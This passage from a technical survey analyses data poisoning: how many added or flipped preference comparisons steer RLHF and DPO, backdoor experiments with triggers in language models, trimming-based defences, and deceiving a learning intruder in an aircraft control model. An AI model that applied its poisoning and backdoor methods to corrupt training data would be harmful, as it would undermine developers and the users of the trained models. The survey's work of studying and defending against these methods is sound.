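$$(w^\top\hat x-z)^2+c\,\|\hat x-x\|^2,$$

where $c$ is the cost of lying. Setting the gradient to zero and solving for the prediction gives

$$w^\top\hat x=\frac{w^\top x+\alpha z}{1+\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\|w\|^2}{c}.$$

The prediction is a weighted average of the one an honest report would give and the one the provider wants. If $w=2$, $c=4$ and $x=5$, the honest prediction is 10. A provider who wants 8 reports 4.5 and gets 9. A larger $w$ makes manipulation easier, because the same lie moves the prediction further. The learner can put this formula into its training objective and choose the $w$ whose predictions, after the expected manipulation, are closest to the true values.

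Bishop and colleagues tested the approach on the medical costs of 1,338 people, who wanted to lower their predicted bill by either $100 or $300. When lying carried a fairly high penalty, the learner's predictions were more accurate than those of ridge regression by at least $45 for the $100 group and at least $120 for the $300 group. Ridge regression is the best rule against a provider who only wants to cause errors, so the gain comes from using information about what the providers want. The gain is modest, since the bills ranged from $1,000 to $63,000. The learner also needs a verified sample that includes each provider's desired prediction, which Bishop and colleagues admit is often impossible to get.

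Stackelberg prediction games are NP-hard in general, but this version with squared errors is not, and solvers for it have improved very quickly. The first method solved several tens of semidefinite programs. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, recount how later work reduced these to one, and then to a simpler cone program that could run more than 20,000 times faster. They themselves found a change of variables,

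$$\tilde w=\frac{2w}{\sqrt c\,(1+\alpha)},\qquad \tilde\alpha=\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha+1},$$

under which $\|\tilde w\|^2+\tilde\alpha^2=1$ and the learner's predictions become linear in $\tilde w$ and $\tilde\alpha$. The whole game turns into ordinary least squares on the surface of a sphere. A sphere is not a convex set, but this is one of the few non-convex problems that algorithms can reliably solve to the global optimum.

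Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, speed this up again by factorising one matrix at the start and reusing the result at every step. On very sparse data with 30,000 features and 15,000 records, their solver took 0.7 seconds, against 342 for the cone program and 1.3 for the best earlier iterative method. With 90,000 records the earlier method was faster, at 2.8 seconds against 9.0, and on dense data the new solver was only about twice as fast as the cone program. The method still works only for linear predictors and squared errors, and it does not yet help a learner choosing a policy over many steps.

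## Adding comparisons to human-preference data

Developers often train language models on comparisons instead of rewards. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, which is easier than scoring each. Such a dataset has no numerical rewards for a steerer to edit, but a steerer who can contribute to it can add comparisons. The perturbation size is the number of comparisons added. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, work out how many comparisons a steerer must add.

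### Two ways to learn from comparisons

Both methods they study use the *Bradley–Terry model*. It assumes that each response $a$ to a prompt $s$ has a hidden reward $r(s,a)$, and that people prefer $a$ to $a'$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(s,a)-r(s,a'))}}.$$

A response wins 73% of the time when its reward is higher by 1, and 95% of the time when it's higher by 3.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) first fits a reward to the comparisons. Nika and colleagues assume a linear reward, $r(s,a)=\omega^\top\phi(s,a)$, where the feature vector $\phi$ describes the response and has length at most 1. Let $z_i$ be the features of the preferred response in comparison $i$ minus those of the rejected one. The learner minimises

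$$\sum_i\log\left(1+e^{-\omega^\top z_i}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\omega\|^2 ,$$

where $\lambda$ keeps the reward small. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy $\mu$. The reference is usually the model as it was before this training. When the learner gives one response per prompt, the solution is $\pi(a\mid s)\propto\mu(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$, so a small $\beta$ lets the reward override the reference.

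*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) fits the policy directly, without learning a separate reward. Solving the last formula for $r$ gives reward differences in terms of the policy, which the learner substitutes into the loss. Here the policy is *log-linear*, $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\propto e^{\theta^\top\psi(s,a)}$, with its own features $\psi$. The loss has the same form as before, except that $\beta(\theta-\theta_\mu)$ replaces $\omega$ inside the sum and the penalty becomes $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_\mu\|^2$, where $\theta_\mu$ is the parameter of the reference policy.

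### Which targets are reachable

Let $\bar D$ be the clean dataset, with $\bar n$ comparisons. The steerer solves

$$\min_D\;|D|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat\pi=L(\bar D\cup D,\mu),\qquad \|\hat\pi-\pi^\dagger\|_1\le\epsilon .$$

The distance adds up the differences in response probabilities, weighting each prompt by how often it occurs.

If $\beta=0$, an RLHF learner always gives the response with the highest value, so the steerer can only teach a deterministic policy. The steerer needs a reward that gives the target a margin over every policy that differs from it in one state, as with edited rewards. If $\beta>0$, every response that the reference might give keeps some probability, so the learned policy can't be exactly deterministic. Log-linear targets are reachable through the reward $\beta(\log\pi^\dagger-\log\mu)$, as long as the reward features can express it. Nika and colleagues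 also prove that an RLHF steerer can get arbitrarily close to a deterministic target by scaling up the reward until it outweighs the KL penalty. DPO fits a log-linear policy directly, so its reachable targets are log-linear too.

### How many comparisons it takes

Each linear reward is a point $\omega$, and the rewards that lead to a policy near the target form a region. Without regularisation, this region is a polytope with one face for each alternative the target has to outperform, while regularisation makes its boundary curved. The learner fits some point $\bar\omega$ to the clean data, and each added comparison moves the fit towards the region. For DPO, the points are policy parameters instead, and the region is a ball around $\theta^\dagger$, the parameter of the target policy.

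To count the comparisons, pick a point $\omega^\dagger$ in the region and let $g$ be the gradient of the clean loss there. The learner settles at $\omega^\dagger$ if the added comparisons cancel $g$. For $n$ comparisons with the same feature difference $z$, this means

$$\frac{n\,z}{1+e^{\omega^{\dagger\top}z}}=g,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad n\,\frac{x}{1+e^x}=\omega^{\dagger\top}g\quad\text{with } x=\omega^{\dagger\top}z .$$

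Here $x$ is the reward gap in the added pair under the steerer's chosen reward. A pair with a tiny gap carries little information about $\omega^\dagger$, while a learner at $\omega^\dagger$ already predicts the outcome of a pair with a large gap. The fraction $x/(1+e^x)$ has a maximum of $\xi\approx0.278$ at $x\approx1.28$, which limits the effect of one comparison. Nika and colleagues' construction therefore uses $|\omega^{\dagger\top}g|/\xi$ comparisons, rounded up. If $g=0$, the clean data already lead the learner to the target, and the steerer adds nothing.

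With no clean data, $g=\lambda\omega^\dagger$ and the number of comparisons is $\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2/\xi$. Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, each described by a single feature whose values differ by 1. The reference gives B 10% of the time, and the steerer wants 90%. The odds of B must rise by a factor of 81, which takes a reward gap of $\beta\ln81\approx4.39\beta$. With $\beta=\lambda=1$, the steerer needs 70 comparisons. Halving $\beta$ halves the required reward gap and reduces the number of comparisons to 18.

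With clean data the bounds get longer. For an unregularised RLHF learner with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the smallest sufficient number satisfies

$$n\le\left\lceil\frac{2\bar n+\lambda}{\xi}\left(\frac{\epsilon'^2SA}{\sigma^2}+\|\bar\omega\|\frac{\epsilon'\sqrt{SA}}{\sigma}\right)\right\rceil .$$

The factor $2\bar n+\lambda$ is the resistance from the clean data and the penalty. The margin is $\epsilon'$, and $\sigma$ is small when the target and some alternative look nearly alike in the features, so that only a large reward separates them. A large $\|\bar\omega\|$ means that the clean data support a strong reward of their own. For regularised RLHF the bound is

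$$n\le\left\lceil\frac1\xi\left(\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2+\frac{2\bar n\|\omega^\dagger\|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\right\rceil ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is 0 for single responses. The size of $\omega^\dagger$ reflects both $\beta$ and the distance between target and reference. In another bound for this case, one term grows with $\beta^2$ and with the KL divergence between the two policies, and the whole bound shrinks when the clean comparisons vary in every feature direction.

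For DPO, Nika and colleagues prove bounds in both directions. The sufficient number grows with $\beta\bar n+\lambda$ and with the distance from the target to the policy that the clean data would produce alone. The necessary number is

$$n\ge2\left\lceil\frac{\lambda}{2\xi}\left(\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_\mu\|-\sqrt{\epsilon'}\right)^2\right\rceil-\bar n ,$$

where $\epsilon'$ is now the squared radius of the ball around $\theta^\dagger$. The bound subtracts $\bar n$ because, in the steerer's best case, every clean comparison already supports the target. When there is no clean data, the upper and lower bounds have the same form and differ only in the tolerance they use.

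*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes these results as showing that the steerer needs to add a number of comparisons proportional to the size of the clean dataset. The theorems prove only that this many are enough. But the number needed probably does grow in proportion when the clean data consistently oppose the target, because $g$ is a sum over all the clean comparisons.

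### Which method is easier to steer

Combining the lower bound for DPO with the upper bound for regularised RLHF gives $n_{\text{DPO}}\ge\kappa\,n_{\text{RLHF}}$ for single responses, where

$$\kappa=\frac{\lambda\left(\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_\mu\|-\sqrt{\epsilon'}\right)^2-\xi\bar n}{\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2+2\bar n\|\omega^\dagger\|}.$$

Nika and colleagues conclude that the farther the target is from the reference, the more strongly DPO holds to the reference compared with RLHF.

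This conclusion depends heavily on $\lambda$. If both methods use the same features, then $\omega^\dagger=\beta(\theta^\dagger-\theta_\mu)$, and with no clean data and negligible tolerance, $\kappa$ is $1/\beta^2$. At $\beta=0.1$, DPO needs a hundred times as many comparisons as RLHF, however far away the target is, because $\lambda$ penalises the whole change in policy under DPO but only the much smaller reward under RLHF. With clean data, $\kappa$ is lower at first and rises towards $1/\beta^2$ as the distance grows.

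On real datasets, the lower bound may be uninformative. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, use 42,537 comparisons about harmlessness. For a dataset of that size with $\lambda=1$, the bound is negative unless the target parameter is at least about 109 away from the reference. In the two-response example, that distance is 4.4. Many DPO learners have no $\lambda$ term, so their bound is never positive.

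### Can the steerer find the pairs it needs?

The counts apply to a steerer that can produce a pair with any feature difference. For a language model, the steerer would have to find a second response whose numerical representation differs from that of the first by almost exactly a given vector. Nika and colleagues do not test whether such text exists. In the two-response example with $\beta=1$, the count of 70 comparisons requires a feature difference of roughly 0.3. If the steerer has only the actual pair, whose difference is 1, it needs about 360 comparisons, because the learner soon gives B a high probability of winning and each repetition then changes it less.

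The steerer must also know the clean data, the reference policy and the learner's features. The analysis keeps these features fixed, although in real language models they change during training. Nika and colleagues say it is unclear whether the attack is feasible without the linear assumptions.

Yang and colleagues let the steerer only reverse existing labels, not choose new pairs. Under log-linear DPO, reversing comparison $i$ shifts the gradient by $\beta z_i$, regardless of the current policy. The steerer must therefore find a set of these fixed vectors that adds up to $-g$, where $g$ is now the clean DPO gradient at the target. Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard, and even a target close to the clean policy may be unreachable. Since no $z_i$ is longer than 2, reaching the target exactly takes at least $\|g\|/(2\beta)$ reversals.

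An ordinary user may have enough access to add comparisons. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that one user's prompts and votes could lastingly change a model trained on user feedback, for instance by giving it false financial news or making its code less secure. Such a user chooses among responses the model produces, and so has much less freedom than the theory assumes.

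### Poisoned language models in experiments

The target in most experiments is a *backdoor*, an unwanted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain feature, called the trigger. A backdoor hardly changes the policy on ordinary prompts, and clean comparisons without the trigger provide little information about what to do when it is present. Installing a backdoor therefore probably takes far fewer examples than changing general behaviour.

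Pathmanathan and colleagues tested attacks with and without a trigger. They reversed the labels on a share of the pairs and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 1 to 5. With a trigger and 0.5% of the pairs reversed (about 212), the rating after five rounds of DPO training was 3.42 when they chose influential pairs and 2.26 when they chose pairs at random. Without a trigger, they needed to reverse 25% of the pairs, chosen the same way, to match the effect of reversing a random 50%. Finding the influential pairs required a model already trained on the clean data, and almost none of the pairs that were influential for Llama 2 were influential for the two other models tested.

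They contrast the 0.5% with the 4% or more that earlier work on RLHF needed. Much of that gap comes from how the pairs were selected, since DPO also needed 4–5% when pairs were chosen at random. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, remove this difference by choosing pairs at random for both methods. On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, reversing 2% of the pairs produced a backdoor that worked every time under DPO, while reversing 5% had no meaningful effect under RLHF with PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF's second step. So DPO was easier to steer, the opposite of the ranking that Nika and colleagues derive for distant targets.

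One likely reason is that Nika's RLHF learner finds the best policy for its reward exactly, while PPO learns only from responses the model produces, so a corrupted reward has no effect under PPO if the response never comes up. Sanderson and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. In larger models, corrupted preference data did produce a working backdoor under PPO if the earlier training on example answers had also been corrupted. That earlier corruption had already made the unwanted responses more likely.

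In Pathmanathan and colleagues' tests, a lower $\beta$ made DPO more vulnerable because it let the model move further from the reference. Yang and colleagues note that a lower $\beta$ also weakens each reversal, so it may take more reversals to cancel a fixed $g$. The two findings are compatible because $g$ also shrinks as $\beta$ falls, except for the part due to $\lambda$.

Models differ widely in how easily they pick up a backdoor. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered 3% of a preference dataset to make 22 models mention a chosen brand or political topic in response to a trigger. Averaged over four such topics, the trigger raised the frequency of mentions by 0.7 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model. Larger models were not reliably more resistant, and the effect was log-linear in the share of data altered. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026)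 reports that models trained by DPO on data with 10% of pairs poisoned learned to rank the poisoned response higher, but this only partly carried over to what they wrote. A log-linear policy with fixed features ties ranking and writing together much more closely.

### Does more clean data help?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that a large clean dataset did not protect models against a backdoor that makes them produce gibberish. It should have protected them if the required number grows with $\bar n$. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.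 When models were fine-tuned on example answers, success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean ones increased from 1,000 to 100,000. Neither experiment used preference pairs, and Souly and colleagues did not check whether the backdoors would survive realistic later training.

Adding clean data can even bring out an unwanted behavior. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 number lists from a copy of it that was instructed to answer in German. Every prompt contained the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists from the original model, with prompts that contained other names or none, it answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael. Longer training without the clean lists had no such effect.

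Clarke and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on the poisoned lists could link German to either the task or the name, and that regularisation favours the task. Adding clean examples of the same task leads the model to link German to the name instead. Unrelated clean data did not have this effect. An auditor who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

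General damage depends instead on the proportion of training text that is corrupted. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, randomly corrupted part of the training text and measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text. The loss in quality grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share, so adding clean text reduces the harm.

### Defences

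Later training on clean data reduces some backdoors. Souly and colleagues saw a language-switching backdoor weaken slowly as clean training continued. Sanderson and colleagues found that clean preference training, by either method, cut a backdoor from an earlier stage to almost nothing, but the backdoor survived in weakened form. When 0.5% of the earlier refusal examples and 1% of the DPO pairs were corrupt, the backdoor worked 100% of the time, compared with 92.8% when the steerer put the whole 1.5% into the DPO pairs. A developer who tests each stage separately would underestimate this risk.

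A learner can also discard the comparisons that could do the most harm. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, give each pair the score $s_i=\beta\|z_i\|$, the size of the gradient shift that reversing it would cause. The score is the same whichever way the label points, so the learner can compute it from corrupted data. If at most $K$ of $N$ labels are false, it removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores. With the scores in descending order, the training gradient then differs from the clean one by at most

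$$\frac{Ks_{K+1}+\sum_{j\le K}s_j}{N}+\frac{Ks_{K+1}}{N-K}.$$

The first term is the cost of losing good data and the second covers the false labels that remain.

This guarantee alone is no reason to trim, because an undefended learner's gradient shifts by at most $\sum_{j\le K}s_j/N$, which is smaller. Trimming helps when the learner would have learned roughly the same from the discarded pairs as from the rest, and the discarded pairs' scores are well above the others. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, it helped most when the false labels were concentrated on high-scoring pairs. Giving these pairs less weight instead of discarding them keeps more of the clean information. Adding a quadratic penalty can limit the steerer's influence further, but it also moves the learner away from what it would have learned from clean data.

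## Misleading an intruder that is learning to attack a control system

The steerers described so far tamper with records by rewriting rewards or adding comparisons. A steerer who runs the system that produces the data can instead make the system behave differently while the learner is watching. Fotiadis and colleagues study a defender (the steerer) who does this to an intruder (the learner). Every measurement the intruder takes is accurate.

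The intruder controls some of the system's actuators, for example two of an aircraft's seven, and wants to disturb the system as much as it can. It doesn't know the system's dynamics, so it tries out inputs, records how the state responds, and computes an attack from the data. The defender knows the dynamics and what the intruder is trying to maximise. While the intruder gathers data, the defender adds its own input, chosen so that the intruder learns a milder attack.

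### Why any correct algorithm gives the same answer

The system runs in continuous time and follows

$$\dot x=Ax+B_uu+B_aa,$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ is the defender's extra input and $a$ is the intruder's input. The matrix $A$ already includes the defender's ordinary controller, so the system is stable when $u$ and $a$ are zero. The intruder looks for a feedback gain $K$, with $a=Kx$, that maximises

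$$\int_0^\infty\left(x^\top Qx-a^\top Ra\right)dt .$$

The first term rewards large deviations and the second charges for effort. A small $R$ describes an intruder for whom strong inputs are cheap.

Without deception, the best attack is $K^*=R^{-1}B_a^\top P$, where $P$ is the smallest positive definite solution of

$$A^\top P+PA+Q+PB_aR^{-1}B_a^\top P=0 .$$

This is the continuous-time form of the Riccati equation from the first section, with a plus sign before the last term because the intruder maximises. A controller that minimises its objective has a finite best result whenever it can stabilise the system, but an intruder can drive its objective to infinity if the penalty on its inputs is small enough, and then the equation has no solution.

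Now suppose the defender sets $u=\Lambda x$, a feedback on the state like any other controller's. The system that the intruder observes is

$$\dot x=(A+B_u\Lambda)x+B_aa .$$

The intruder has never seen $A$ by itself, so it takes $A+B_u\Lambda$ for the real dynamics. Any algorithm that correctly solves the intruder's problem finds the best attack on the system that produced the data. That attack is $K_u(\Lambda)=R^{-1}B_a^\top P_u$, where $P_u$ is the smallest positive definite solution of the altered Riccati equation

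$$A_\Lambda^\top P_u+P_uA_\Lambda+Q+P_uB_aR^{-1}B_a^\top P_u=0,\qquad A_\Lambda=A+B_u\Lambda .$$

The defender can therefore predict the result from the dynamics and the intruder's objective, without any data or knowledge of which algorithm the intruder runs. Fotiadis and colleagues checked this with two published algorithms, only one of which requires the intruder to know $B_a$, the effect of its own inputs. Both converged to the gain the defender had predicted.

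Because $\Lambda x$ is linear in the state, the data fit a linear system exactly, so an intruder who checks how well its model fits will find nothing odd. Once the defender switches the deception off, the intruder has a gain designed for a different system, and the real one follows $\dot x=(A+B_aK_u)x$.

### A system with one state

Fotiadis and colleagues give an example with $A=-1$, $B_u=B_a=1$ and $Q=1$, in which all the matrices are numbers. Left alone, the state decays at rate 1. The Riccati equation becomes $P^2-2RP+R=0$, which for $R>1$ gives

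$$K^*=1-\sqrt{1-1/R}.$$

At $R=2$ the natural attack has a gain of 0.29, so the state still returns to rest, but at rate 0.71 instead of 1. For $R<1$ the equation has no solution, and the intruder can make the state grow without limit.

To find the deception that induces a chosen attack gain $k$, put $P_u=Rk$ into the altered equation. It becomes $2R(A+\Lambda)k+1+Rk^2=0$, and therefore

$$A+\Lambda=-\frac{1+Rk^2}{2Rk}.$$

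When $R=0.5$, the intruder could destabilise the system. For a target gain of $k=0.2$, the formula gives $A+\Lambda=-5.1$, so $\Lambda=-4.1$. The intruder then observes a system that returns to rest about five times as fast as the real one. Because every disturbance dies out quickly, effort put into the attack seems to achieve little, and the intruder chooses a small gain. Against the real system, that gain leaves a decay rate of $1-0.2=0.8$.

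A milder target requires a stronger deception. For small $k$ the formula is close to $\Lambda=-1/(2Rk)$, whose magnitude grows without bound as $k$ approaches 0. With $R=0.5$, a target of 0.02 requires $\Lambda=-49$, and a target of 0.002 requires $\Lambda=-499$. No finite $\Lambda$ gives $k=0$, so the defender can never teach this intruder to do nothing. The same holds with more states, because $P_u$ is positive definite and $R^{-1}B_a^\top P_u$ therefore can't be zero unless the intruder's inputs have no effect.

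A deception that is too weak also fails. At $R=0.5$ the altered equation has the required solution only when $\Lambda$ is below about $-0.41$. When $\Lambda$ is between $-0.5$ and $-0.41$, the intruder learns a gain between 1 and 1.41. This attack leaves the observed system stable, but any gain above 1 makes the real system unstable. The defender therefore needs $\Lambda<-0.5$ for the learned attack to be safe.

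### The defender's optimisation problem

The defender chooses a target gain $\bar K$ and solves

$$\min_{\Lambda,\,P_u}\;\|K_u(\Lambda)-\bar K\|_F^2+\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda^\top\Gamma\Lambda),$$

subject to the altered Riccati equation, with $P_u$ as its smallest positive definite solution. The first term adds up the squared errors in all the entries of the learned gain. The second is the penalty on the perturbation size, here the size of the deceptive gain, with a positive definite weight matrix $\Gamma$. The intruder's optimisation is the lower level of this bilevel problem, and the Riccati equation replaces it.

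The penalty makes sense even though a strong $\Lambda$ made the one-state system sturdier. The ordinary controller usually balances performance against effort, and extra feedback moves the system away from that balance. In the aircraft simulations, for example, the ordinary controller is the optimal solution to a linear-quadratic problem, so any further feedback raises the objective that the controller minimises.

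To find the optimum, Fotiadis and colleagues attach a matrix of Lagrange multipliers $\Pi$ to the Riccati constraint and set the derivatives to zero. Write $E=K_u(\Lambda)-\bar K$ for the error in the learned gain and $F=A+B_u\Lambda+B_aK_u(\Lambda)$ for the closed loop that the intruder observes under its own best attack. Any optimum then satisfies the altered Riccati equation together with

$$F\Pi+\Pi F^\top+B_aR^{-1}E+E^\top R^{-1}B_a^\top=0,$$

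$$\Lambda=-\Gamma^{-1}B_u^\top P_u\Pi .$$

The equation for $\Pi$ is a *Lyapunov equation*. It is linear in $\Pi$ and has exactly one solution when $F$ is stable.

These conditions show that the defender's best deception always leaves some error unless the target is the intruder's natural attack. If $E$ were zero, the Lyapunov equation would give $\Pi=0$, the last line would give $\Lambda=0$, and the intruder would learn its natural attack. Some error remains because removing the last of it would take more effort than it is worth.

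Each equation is easy to solve alone, but the equations depend on one another. The Riccati equation contains $\Lambda$, the Lyapunov equation contains $\Lambda$ and $P_u$, and the formula for $\Lambda$ contains $P_u$ and $\Pi$. Fotiadis and colleagues note that the equations are hard to solve by hand even for a control system with one state.

### Solving the equations in turn

Their algorithm, a form of *successive over-relaxation*, starts from some deceptive gain that costs no more than $\Lambda=0$ and repeats four steps:

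1. Solve the altered Riccati equation for $P_u$, using the current $\Lambda$.
2. Solve the Lyapunov equation for $\Pi$, using $\Lambda$ and the new $P_u$.
3. Compute a proposal $\Lambda'=-\Gamma^{-1}B_u^\top P_u\Pi$.
4. Replace $\Lambda$ with $\Lambda+\omega(\Lambda'-\Lambda)$, where $\omega$ is a step size.

The procedure stops when $\Lambda$ barely changes between iterations. With $\omega=1$, step 4 applies the proposal in full, and the procedure is the classical Gauss–Seidel method, which may never converge.

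The one-state system shows how this happens. Let $R=2$, $\Gamma=0.01$ and $\bar K=0$, and start from $\Lambda=0$. Step 1 gives $P_u=0.586$ and a learned gain of 0.293. Step 2 gives $\Pi=0.207$, and step 3 gives the proposal $\Lambda'=-0.586\times0.207/0.01\approx-12.1$. Accepting this proposal in full lowers the learned gain to 0.02, but the penalty becomes far larger than the original error. The next proposal is close to zero, and $\Lambda$ then alternates between roughly $-12$ and $-0.003$.

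With $\omega=0.05$, the first update moves $\Lambda$ only to $-0.61$. The learned gain falls to 0.16 and the total cost from 0.086 to 0.031. Over further rounds, $\Lambda$ settles at about $-0.96$, with a learned gain of 0.13.

The small steps work because the procedure is a form of gradient descent. Let $\tilde J(\Lambda)$ be the defender's cost when $P_u$ follows from $\Lambda$. Differentiating the Riccati equation gives the change in $P_u$ for a small change in $\Lambda$, and putting this into the cost yields

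$$\frac{d\tilde J}{d\Lambda}=2\left(\Gamma\Lambda+B_u^\top P_u\Pi\right).$$

Step 4 is then the same as

$$\Lambda\;\leftarrow\;\Lambda-\tfrac12\,\omega\,\Gamma^{-1}\frac{d\tilde J}{d\Lambda}.$$

This is the implicit gradient from the first section, and $B_u^\top P_u\Pi$ is the part that accounts for how $\Lambda$ affects what the intruder learns. Using $\Pi$ also saves a lot of computation. For an aircraft with five state variables and seven actuators, $\Lambda$ has 35 entries, and differentiating $P_u$ with respect to each would mean solving 35 Lyapunov equations, while the algorithm needs to solve only one per round.

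### When it converges

Two things could stop the descent. A step could lead to a $\Lambda$ for which the Riccati equation has no suitable solution, as happens above $-0.41$ in the example with $R=0.5$. The gradient could also change so sharply that no fixed step size is safe. Fotiadis and colleagues exclude both by requiring the target to be close to the natural attack. Let $S$ solve

$$(A+B_aK^*)^\top S+S(A+B_aK^*)=-2I,$$

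and let $\lambda$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $\Gamma$. Their condition is

$$\|K^*-\bar K\|_F\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon}{2}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{\lambda}}{\sqrt{\lambda}\,\|SB_a\|_F+\|SB_u\|_F}\qquad\text{for some }\epsilon\in(0,1).$$

The closer the natural attack brings the system to instability, the larger the matrix $S$ and the smaller the permitted distance. Under this condition, and with a small enough $\omega$, the equations stay solvable in every round, the cost never rises, and the gradient tends to zero. The limit is a stationary point, where no small change in $\Lambda$ lowers the cost to first order. It is guaranteed to be a minimum if $\Gamma$ is also large enough.

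A weaker condition, without the factor $\epsilon/2$ and with a strict inequality, is supposed to guarantee that a best deception exists. The printed proof of this contains a slip. Doing nothing costs $\|K^*-\bar K\|_F^2$, so under the best deception the learned gain is at most $\|K^*-\bar K\|_F$ away from the *target*. The proof uses the same bound for the distance between the learned gain and the *natural* gain $K^*$. By the triangle inequality, that distance can be up to twice as large, so the argument only supports the condition

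$$\|K^*-\bar K\|_F<\frac{\sqrt{\lambda}}{2\sqrt{\lambda}\,\|SB_a\|_F+\|SB_u\|_F}.$$

The stricter condition for convergence implies this one, and its own proof applies the triangle inequality correctly. The convergence result therefore stands.

Both conditions seem much stricter than necessary for the algorithm to work. In the one-state example with $R=2$ and $\Gamma=0.01$, the convergence condition allows only targets within 0.032 of the natural gain, but the algorithm still found the optimum for a target of 0, which is 0.293 away. The theorem covers that target only if $\Gamma$ is above about 23. With a penalty that large, the best deception lowers the learned gain from 0.293 to 0.291, which is too small a change to be useful.

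The conditions are this strict because they allow for targets in every direction, including attacks worse than the natural one. A defender usually wants a milder attack, which keeps the system further from instability. For the target $\bar K=0$, Fotiadis and colleagues prove that an optimal deception exists under different conditions, namely that the penalty is small enough and that the defender's inputs can reproduce any effect the intruder's inputs can have on the system. The proof doesn't show that the algorithm finds this optimum. For small penalties and mild targets, the main evidence that the algorithm works comes from simulations.

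If the natural attack destabilises the system, there is no finite optimum $K^*$, so neither condition can be stated. The defender then starts the algorithm from a strong $\Lambda$ that makes the observed system very stable, so that the first Riccati equation has a solution. This works only if the defender's actuators can influence every part of the state.

### Tests on a model aircraft

The simulations use a linearised model of the ADMIRE benchmark aircraft. The intruder controls two actuators, with $Q=I$ and $R=0.6I$, and the defender aims for $\bar K=0$ with $\Gamma=0.001I$ and $\omega=0.001$. The deceptive gain settled after about 3,500 rounds, and the cost fell in every round.

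The learned attack has ten entries, one for each pair of actuator and state variable. The deception cut nine of them to between 0.5% and 27% of their natural size and left one at 94%. The objective function adds up squared errors in absolute terms, so shrinking an entry that is already small barely reduces the total, which may explain the exception.

How much this protects the aircraft depends on how harmful the natural attack would have been. Fotiadis and colleagues measured the *state energy*, the integral of $\|x(t)\|^2$ over time, for several values of the intruder's effort cost:

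| Intruder's effort cost | State energy, natural attack | State energy, after deception | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R=0.2I$ | infinite (unstable) | 0.00795 | avoids instability |
| $R=0.4I$ | 0.02284 | 0.00792 | 65% |
| $R=0.6I$ | 0.00823 | 0.00791 | 4% |
| $R=0.8I$ | 0.00806 | 0.00791 | 2% |

After deception, the energy is nearly the same in every row, probably because the remaining attack has little effect and the aircraft behaves almost as it would without an intruder. At $R=0.6I$, the setting of the main test, a large cut in the attack therefore reduced the energy by only 4%. The deception helps most against intruders who can use strong inputs.

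A separate test set $R=0.1I$, where the natural attack also destabilises the aircraft. The defender started the algorithm from a gain that gave the observed system eigenvalues of $-100$. This starting point was far from the optimum, so the algorithm took many more rounds to converge. Under the attack the intruder then learned, the aircraft's slowest disturbance still decayed at a rate of 1.66.

Smaller values of the penalty weight $\Gamma$ brought the learned attack closer to zero, but the algorithm took more rounds to converge. Lowering $\Gamma$ also seems to have diminishing returns. In the one-state case, when $\Gamma$ is small, the best deception leaves a learned gain roughly proportional to $\Gamma^{1/4}$, so reducing the gain tenfold means reducing $\Gamma$ about ten-thousandfold.

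### Wrong guesses about the intruder

The defender has to guess $Q$ and $R$, which describe what the intruder wants. If the target is zero and the real intruder cares less about deviations than the defender assumed, and at least as much about effort, the defender's cost is no higher than planned. A cautious defender can therefore assume an aggressive intruder. For other wrong guesses, Fotiadis and colleagues prove that the defender can still bring its cost as close to the planned value as desired by making the penalty small enough.

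They also tested the aircraft deception designed for $Q=I$ and $R=0.6I$ against an intruder with $Q=5I$ and $R=2I$. Nine of the ten entries in the learned attack were between 0.1% and 25% of their natural size, and the tenth was 8% of its natural size with the opposite sign. Multiplying an objective by a constant doesn't change its optimum, so this intruder behaves like one with $Q=I$ and $R=0.4I$. The test therefore covers a fairly small error, in which the defender overestimates the intruder's penalty on effort by 50%.

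Larger errors in estimating the intruder's effort cost $R$ can make the real system unstable. In the one-state system, an intruder with $R=0.5$ learns a gain of 0.2 when $\Lambda=-4.1$. If $R$ is actually 0.25, the learned gain doubles to 0.41, and the real system remains stable. At $R=0.1$, the learned gain is 1.10 and the real system becomes unstable. The deception fails for any $R$ below about 0.11, so this defender can overestimate $R$ by a factor of four but not five.

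### Misleading the legitimate controller

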